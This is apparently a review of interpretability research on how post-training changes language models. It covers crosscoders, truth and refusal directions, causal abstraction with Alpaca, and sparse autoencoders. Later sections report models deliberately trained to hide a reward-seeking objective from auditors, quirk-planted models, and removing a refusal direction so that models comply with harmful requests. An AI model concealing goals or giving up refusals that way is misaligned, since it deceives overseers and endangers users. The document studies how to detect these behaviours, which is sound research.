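An ordinary crosscoder often misses the effects of narrow fine-tuning, because it spends most of its limited capacity on what the two models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the dictionary for differences and added a term to the loss:

extra loss = |(tuned activations − untuned activations) − f₁ × (c₁ − b₁) − f₂ × (c₂ − b₂) − …|²

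The sum includes only the reserved concepts, so the crosscoder has to use them to explain what changed. Kassem and colleagues tried this on ten models with known quirks from fine-tuning, such as believing false baking advice, hiding a secret word or giving misaligned answers. The method found directions that influenced the trained behaviour in all ten, though only weakly for a preference learned subliminally. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on no more than five of the models. To check for false alarms, they also compared a model with an identical copy of itself, and no concept stood out.

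They then added the directions to the activations of models that had not had the narrow fine-tuning, and this often produced the same behaviour. One untuned model normally denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed once the direction was added. Its later layers could evidently already turn that direction into the false claim, which favours the reweighting explanation. However, the direction was added artificially, so the result does not show that the untuned model would ever produce it on its own.

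Reserving part of the dictionary for differences between models can also cause errors. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) gave each model its own section of the dictionary. On artificial data, where they knew the right answer, this method found more of the concepts exclusive to one model but usually produced more false positives. They consider this a good trade for safety checks, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than examining a harmless one.

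### Knowledge and truthfulness

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with SFT-only and fully post-trained versions, which helps separate the effect of SFT from that of later stages. To locate factual knowledge, they paired false statements with true ones, such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They copied activations from the true statement into the false one at every layer and position, and recorded where this made the model more likely to answer "true".

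For Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting maps were almost identical before and after tuning. Across seven sets of statements, the maps from both the SFT-only and instruct versions had a correlation of about 0.98 or higher with those from the base model. Most of the statements had no particular connection to the tuning data, but one set came directly from it and gave the same result.

Copying activations from the base model into a tuned model nearly always worked, while copying them the other way often failed. The tuned models could therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, but they had also developed new ones that the base model could not use. So tuning does more than reweight existing representations, even for factual knowledge, where the evidence for continuity is strongest.

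The models' internal representation of truth changed even less. Du and colleagues computed a "truthfulness direction" by subtracting the average activations on false statements from those on true ones. A classifier built from the base model's direction identified true statements in the tuned models about as well as one built from their own, with less than 4 percentage points between them. Adding the base model's direction to a tuned model's activations also switched its answers between "true" and "false" about as effectively as adding its own. This agrees with Laubrock's finding that base models represent truth well even when they answer badly. The directions that separate different roles, including the Assistant axis, were also very similar before and after tuning.

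### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in an instruct model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. The calculation is similar to the one for truthfulness:

refusal direction = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

Adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. Du and colleagues tested whether the base model already has it, using Llama 3.1 8B and 100 requests of each kind. The table shows how often each version refused:

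| Test | Base | SFT only (Tülu 3) | Instruct (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, no change | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, own direction removed | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful requests, base direction removed | n/a | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless requests, own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless requests, base direction added | n/a | 85% | 8% |

The base model refused about a fifth of the harmful requests, so it had some tendency to refuse before tuning. This tendency may come from refusals by people in the pre-training text or from transcripts of other AI assistants. The test counts any response that begins with a phrase such as "I can't" as a refusal, so it may include some responses that aren't refusals.

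The base model's refusal direction was very different from those of the tuned models. Removing it from the tuned models had almost no effect, whereas removing the instruct model's own direction nearly eliminated its refusals. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. However, an earlier experiment by Kissane and colleagues found some continuity, since adding an instruct model's refusal direction to its base model also caused refusals. The base model can apparently act on this direction, but post-training changes when and how the network produces it.

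The SFT-only model complicates this conclusion. Adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, so that direction still had some effect. With its own direction removed, the SFT model still refused 79% of harmful requests, which suggests that its refusals, unlike the instruct model's in this test, did not depend on a single direction. The Allen Institute for AI trained the SFT model and Meta trained the instruct model, using different data, so this difference could come from the data rather than from later stages of post-training concentrating refusal in one direction. Minder and colleagues found several refusal concepts in Gemma, which also suggests that a single direction may summarise a more complicated mechanism.

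### Confidence

Instruct models are often more confident than their base models. One possible cause that researchers have examined inside the network is a small group of "entropy neurons" in the last feed-forward layer. These neurons make the model's probabilities more or less concentrated without changing which token ranks first, much like a setting for how random the output is. If tuning had changed them, that might explain the overconfidence.

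Du and colleagues selected ten such neurons in each model and found that the base and tuned versions shared most of them, with very similar properties. Changes to these neurons therefore cannot explain the difference in confidence, and the researchers found no other component that does.

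## Why interpretability researchers study instruction-tuned models

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. Many of them study instruct models, for several reasons that are each sound up to a point. These models do what a prompt asks and resemble the assistants people use. Some behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, develops mostly in tuning. Researchers can also compare an instruct model with its base model, and other teams can repeat the work where the weights and data are public.

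### Behaviour reliable enough to explain

Researchers can study how a model solves a problem only if the model can solve it. A base model may find the answer but write something else, whereas an instruction-tuned model told to reply with one word usually does so. A program can then change the network in thousands of small ways and record how each change affects that word.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, chose Alpaca for this reason. They wanted a task with at least one intermediate step, since a task without one leaves little to explain. They tried mathematics, logic, coding and other problems on several instruct models, including Vicuna and Dolly, and found few that the models did well. In the task they chose, the prompt gives a price range and a price, and Alpaca must say yes if the price is in the range and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time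 when the range was between $2.50 and $7.50 wide. The researchers excluded other widths because it made too many mistakes on them.

Base models can also behave reliably. One of the most studied tasks in interpretability uses GPT-2, a small base model from 2019. The prompt is an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. GPT-2 correctly continues with "Mary" about 92% of the time. A base model is good enough when the task can be written as an unfinished sentence, but a rule such as the one about prices is easier to state as an instruction.

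### Four ways to check a price

Wu and colleagues wrote down four algorithms that Alpaca might be using:

| Algorithm | Intermediate value |
|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point of the range |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds, stored as a single item |

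All four algorithms always give the right answer. For example, suppose the range is $1.30 to $8.55 and the price is $9.50. The boundary algorithms compare the price with each bound and answer no because it is above the lower bound but not below the upper one. The mid-point algorithm calculates that the price is $4.575 from the middle of the range, $4.925. It also answers no, because that distance is more than half the width of the range, which is $3.625. Since the outputs are identical, researchers can only tell which algorithm the network resembles from the intermediate values.

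The test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which says that an algorithm is a faithful simplified description of a network if changing a value in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network. Researchers check this with interchange interventions, a form of patching. They use the algorithm to predict the result, then copy a value from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another.

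Suppose that the range stays at $1.30 to $8.55, and that a researcher copies the result of the upper-bound check from a price of $3.50 to a price of $9.50:

| Price | Above the lower bound? | Below the upper bound? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.50 | True | True | Yes |
| $9.50 | True | False | No |
| $9.50, with the upper-bound check from $3.50 | True | True | Yes |

The researcher then makes the same swap in Alpaca. They run it on $3.50, save the part of the activations that supposedly holds the upper-bound check, and put it into the run on $9.50. If Alpaca now outputs "yes", its output matches the algorithm's for this swap.

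One such success proves little, because copying Alpaca's finished answer for $3.50 would also produce a yes. Wu and colleagues give an example that avoids this problem. A price of $1.50 is too low for a range of $2.50 to $7.50, and a price of $9.50 is too high for a range of $3.50 to $8.50, so both correct answers are no. If the result of the lower-bound check from the second prompt replaces the one in the first, the algorithm's answer becomes yes, whereas copying the second prompt's finished answer would give another no.

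The share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is called interchange intervention accuracy.

### Finding where the network keeps a value

At each token, every layer of Alpaca produces a list of 4,096 activations. The result of the upper-bound check could be spread across hundreds of them, mixed with other information, so swapping individual activations may miss it. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of activations. If v is a direction of length 1, a swap along it is:

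new activations = base + (v · source − v · base) × v

"Base" means the activations from the prompt that the researcher is changing, and "source" means those from the prompt that supplies the value. Suppose there are only two activations, and v is (0.6, 0.8), base is (1, −2) and source is (3, 4). The dot product with v is −1 for the base and 5 for the source, a difference of 6, so the new activations are (1, −2) + 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.6, 2.8). Their dot product with v is 5, the same as the source's, and the base's component at right angles to v is unchanged.

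An earlier method from the same group, distributed alignment search (DAS), finds suitable directions by learning a rotation of the language model's activations. It keeps the model frozen and adjusts the rotation until swapping some of the rotated numbers produces the answers that the algorithm predicts. But researchers had to choose how many numbers to swap, and trying every possibility would take far too long in a large model.

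Boundless DAS learns this as well. It gives each rotated number a weight m between 0 and 1 and mixes the two prompts:

new rotated number = (1 − m) × base + m × source

At the start of training, the weights change gradually from 0 to 1 across the list, which lets training move the boundaries of the swapped part. The change sharpens during training until every weight is 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues searched seven layers, at each token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, using 20,000 training examples for each search. For Alpaca, the rotation alone contains 16.8 million numbers, enough to raise the concern that the method could create the structure it is supposed to discover.

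### What Alpaca seems to do

The table shows the highest agreement for each algorithm at any layer and token, and the approximate agreement with a random rotation in place of the learned one:

| Algorithm | Highest agreement | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

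Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85 is roughly the most that an algorithm can be expected to reach, though a swap sometimes corrects a mistake and raises the figure. Both boundary algorithms reach that level, and they are compatible because the left-boundary algorithm is a less detailed version of the other. The remaining two get less than halfway from their random baseline to 0.85. Each figure is the best across three runs and many locations, which makes every algorithm look somewhat better than it is but can't explain so large a difference between them.

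The boundary checks appeared most clearly around layer 10, just after the price, and again in later layers at the last token of the prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca finishes the checks soon after processing the price, then copies the results to the last token, where it produces its answer. Each value took up about 200 to 400 of the 4,096 rotated numbers, or 5% to 10%.

To see whether they had found a general mechanism, they kept the learned rotation and changed the prompts:

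| Change to the prompt | Alpaca's accuracy | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A different range ($2.51 to $5.51 in place of $5.49 to $8.49) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| An irrelevant sentence at the start, such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams" | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Answers of "True" and "False" in place of "Yes" and "No" | 0.84 | 0.83 |

If the rotation only pushed Alpaca towards the word "Yes", it should have failed in the last row, where the answer was "True". Agreement did fall in the top few layers at the final token, where the network presumably turns the result into a word, but not in the earlier locations.

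Wu and colleagues also collected 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong. Agreement with the two-boundary algorithm was still 0.71, with a similar pattern across layers and tokens. They suggest that Alpaca was using the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly missing the right answer.

The study did not apply the method to LLaMA, the pre-trained model from which Stanford made Alpaca. It therefore shows how an instruction-tuned model does a task, but not whether tuning created the boundary checks. The circuit for tracking objects in boxes was in LLaMA 7B before tuning, and the boundary checks may have been too.

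### Could the method create what it finds?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that a swap along a learned direction can change a model's answer without revealing how the model normally produces it. Their toy example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three internal numbers:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2 × h₂ + h₃

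The input reaches the output only through h₃, because the output does not depend on h₁ and h₂ is always zero. Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and a researcher swaps along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The sum of h₁ and h₂ must rise from 1 to 5, and the swap divides this increase of 4 equally between them. The result is h₁ = 3, h₂ = 2 and h₃ = 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

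The swap produces exactly the output that the source input would have given, but it does so by using the information in h₁, which does not affect the output, to activate h₂, which the network never uses. A method that searches for any direction with the right effect could easily choose this one. Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, where DAS identified a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to store the order of the names Mary and John, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They think such directions probably exist in many feed-forward layers.

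Wu, Geiger and colleagues, the inventors of DAS, replied a few months later in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They object to the word "illusion", since the directions are real facts about the network. They also criticise the test for illusions, which splits a direction into a part that affects the next layer and a part that doesn't, then repeats the swap with only the first part. If the effect shrinks, the direction counts as illusory. When they applied the test to h₃, the correct direction in the toy network, the output reached only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify even the correct direction as illusory.

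That calculation depends on Wu and colleagues not rescaling the part of the direction that the next layer reads, which is shorter than the original. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov's code does, gives h₂ = 1.6 and h₃ = 1.8, so the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues mention this rescaling but expect it to make the problem worse. The mixture of h₁ and h₂ also passes the rescaled test, so the toy network is too simple to show whether the test works. Their general point is still reasonable, because in a real network the next layer may not read all of a good representation.

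Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about GPT-2. In the feed-forward layers that Makelov and colleagues examined, swaps produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything, compared with about 85% for Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had used a more lenient measure, which records how far a swap moves the scores of the two names even if the answer stays the same.

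The objection is also weaker against the Alpaca result because Wu and colleagues swapped activations that pass from one layer to the next, where Makelov and colleagues consider swaps less likely to mislead. Makelov and colleagues themselves used DAS on such activations in GPT-2 and found a direction for name order that passed further checks.

### More than one explanation can fit

Even if a swap uses the network's normal route, a different algorithm might fit just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect agreement, including some for each algorithm. When they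 started from the network instead, they found 85 sub-networks that could each compute XOR alone, and each had about 536 consistent interpretations on average.

Larger networks allowed many more explanations. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had only one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models are far larger but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to predict from these results how they will behave.

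The boundary algorithms matched Alpaca best of the four that Wu and colleagues tried, but an algorithm nobody has thought of might match it equally well. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful without being unique if it correctly predicts what a model will do and how to change it, and they read part of the reply to Makelov as a defence of this kind. Such an explanation may be enough for someone who wants to control a model, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether the model is deceiving them, because two algorithms that agree on every test prompt could differ on the next one.

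Sutter and colleagues raised a more basic problem in 2025. DAS can only rotate the activations, a restriction that the theory of causal abstraction does not require. They proved that if the mapping between network and algorithm can be any function, every network matches every algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. In one experiment, flexible mappings reached 100% agreement on the task about Mary and John, even though the language models had random weights and could not do the task at all. A flexible mapping can in effect do the computation itself, so agreement is evidence about the network only if the mapping is simple.

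A rotation is fairly simple, and Wu and colleagues had already tried theirs on a LLaMA network with random weights. The best agreement was 69%, hardly better than the 66% from always giving the most common answer. Agreement fell to 0% on the changed prompts and when they moved the rotation to a second random network. The tests with new ranges, irrelevant sentences and different answer words are therefore better evidence for the boundary checks than the high agreement in the main experiment.

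### Behaviour that begins in tuning

Some behaviours are hard to study in a base model because they are rare there. As Minder and colleagues put it, many behaviours of interest are "introduced during fine-tuning". Refusal, the best example, was much less common in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B than in the tuned ones. Other cases, such as sycophancy, are less clear, because the larger PaLM models were already sycophantic before instruction tuning.

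Researchers also study instruct models because they are closer than base models to the assistants people use. But an explanation of Alpaca, which was trained only with supervised fine-tuning, may miss mechanisms that those assistants develop in later stages of training.

The models researchers study are also smaller than the leading commercial models, whose weights outsiders cannot examine. Most of the work on base and instruct pairs uses models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. There is some evidence that concepts carry over from small models to large ones. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used a simple linear mapping to move sparse autoencoders between models of different sizes and concluded that small and large models represent information in very similar ways. But two models can share concepts and use them differently.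 For instance, training on insecure code reliably caused broad misalignment only in the largest of 12 open models. Small open models seem reasonable for studying how a model represents facts or recognises a harmful request, but they seem a poor guide to how often a much larger model will misbehave.

### Comparing with the base model

A base model is an unusually good control for studying an instruct model because the two share the same architecture and pre-training, and differ only in the instruct model's later training. The main practical difficulty in comparing them is the chat template.

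If a researcher gives both models plain text, the instruct model is outside its usual format, as in the study of false claims about Lionel Messi. If both get the chat template, the base model has to process unfamiliar markers. If each gets its own format, the difference between the models includes the effect of the format. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Feature Drift*, which compared refusal in two versions of Gemma 2 2B. They read the instruct model's activations at the last token of the template and the base model's at a line break after the request, so some of the differences they found may come from this difference in position.

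The chat template matters because many of the concepts that Minder and colleagues found only in a chat model were active mainly on template tokens. The most informative design is to run both the base model and the instruction-tuned model with and without the template. Researchers can then estimate the effects of the weights and the format separately, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did for calibration.

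### Do tools transfer between the two models?

Training sparse autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to train one on a base model and use it on every model derived from it. A common test replaces a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Transfer works well by this measure. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports that autoencoders trained on the base model hurt the instruct model's predictions only slightly more than those trained on the instruct model itself. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports the same for Dream 7B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, except in the deepest layer it tested.

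The increase in loss can be a misleading measure, however. In *Llama Scope* (2024), an autoencoder trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B increased the loss by 0.162 in the base model but by only 0.090 in the instruct model. This is surprising because the autoencoder was not trained on the instruct model. *Llama Scope* attributes the difference to the test on the instruct model, which used chat text and was less sensitive to reconstruction errors.

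Galichin and colleagues separated the effects of text and model on how well autoencoders transfer from base to instruct models. They trained autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then measured how much of the variation in activations each autoencoder failed to explain. Switching from web text to chat text, while keeping the base model, increased the unexplained share by about 5%. Switching to the instruct model added another 2% to 3%, so most of the increase came from the change of text. For the Qwen autoencoders, the unexplained share rose very little in either step, probably because Qwen's base models had already been trained on a lot of conversation.

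Galichin and colleagues also looked at tokens on which the base and instruct models had clearly different activations, which made up 13% to 17% of the total, depending on the layer. The base autoencoder could still describe the instruct model's activations on these tokens, but it used largely different features from its dictionary. They call this feature drift and argue that tuning makes old concepts active in new situations. This agrees with the evidence for reweighting, but an autoencoder trained on a base model can only describe an instruct model in terms of the base model's concepts, so the method probably underestimates anything new. *Gemma Scope* suggests that tuning mostly reweights old features and adds a few chat-specific ones that have little effect on the prediction of ordinary text.

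Those few could be the ones that matter most for safety. According to *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), base and chat autoencoders for a Gemma model had similar overall losses, but the chat autoencoder reproduced the refusal direction better, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 compared with 0.86 for the base one. Squaring these figures shows that the chat autoencoder captured about 96% of the direction and the base one about 74%.

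The text used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can matter more than the model it is trained on. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes autoencoders trained on a small Qwen chat model's activations on web text. They did not produce a clear, compact description of refusal, even though the model could refuse. Training on conversations improved the result. Web text presumably contains few requests that a chat model would refuse, so the autoencoder sees few examples from which to learn the concept. For a study of how an assistant behaves, it is worth at least training a base model's autoencoder further on chat data.

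Autoencoders also vary by chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, two autoencoders trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B shared about 30% of their features, though they differed only in their random starting weights. If a researcher trains one autoencoder on a base model and another on its instruct model, many features will appear in only one of them for reasons unrelated to tuning.

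### Public models and tools

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem. It provides autoencoders for every layer of the base and instruct versions of Gemma 3, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For each instruct model, the team took the finished base autoencoder and continued training it on Gemma's own replies to real users' prompts. Because the instruct autoencoder starts with the base autoencoder's features, researchers can compare the two feature by feature. The collection also includes transcoders, which imitate what a feed-forward layer computes and help researchers trace how one concept leads to another.

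Google DeepMind (2025) released the tools that December and presented chatbot analysis as one of their main uses. The same team has become less confident in the underlying method. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has "deprioritized fundamental research" on tools such as sparse autoencoders, and McDougall and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how to measure an autoencoder's quality.

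Gemma's training data are private, so these tools can show that a concept has changed but not which examples changed it. Olmo 3 is more useful for tracing a change to its examples, because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published the data for every training stage. Ai2 also released RL-Zero versions, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Comparing these with the Think and Instruct versions can help show which changes need SFT.

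Researchers can also use public checkpoints to experiment with the training itself. In a project that Ai2 describes, Chang, Park and colleagues restarted the pre-training of earlier Olmo models with new facts inserted into the text, then watched the models learn the facts and later forget them. A quicker way to examine the training data is OLMoTrace (Ai2, 2025), which finds passages that match parts of a model's response word for word. A match shows that the model could have learned the phrase from that passage, but not that the passage caused the response. A model can also learn an idea from text that shares no long phrase with its answer.

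The record is also incomplete because the Think and Instruct recipes distil a variety of other models, both open and closed, as the developers explain in the Interconnects article *Olmo 3*. A researcher can trace a habit of Olmo's to a training response that another company's model wrote, but usually not to what caused the habit in that model.

### Models with planted behaviour

Researchers who think they have found a hidden tendency in an ordinary model have no known answer to check it against. They therefore test their methods on models fine-tuned to have a hidden tendency they already know about, and check whether the methods find it. Kassem and colleagues tested their version of the crosscoder this way on ten models.

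In an auditing game, investigators look for a model's secret without being told what it is. Anthropic researchers described one in 2025, in which they trained a model to pursue whatever it believed the scoring models in RLHF would reward, including habits users would not want, and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated, knowing only that the model had a worrying objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary conversations with the model. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or data, did not. There were too few teams to measure how much each method contributed, but the result suggests that access to the weights and data matters. McDougall and colleagues hope others will use Gemma Scope 2 on problems that include auditing games.

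Planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that arises from a developer's real post-training. Minder and colleagues reported in another 2025 paper that narrow fine-tuning leaves obvious traces in a model. The average difference between the tuned and original models' activations, measured on the first few tokens of unrelated text, was often enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. Real post-training covers thousands of subjects, and an unwanted tendency might come from a tiny part of it. A method that succeeds on a narrowly tuned model may work only because the training was narrow, and could fail on a released assistant. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces, so models trained this way should be a harder and more realistic test.
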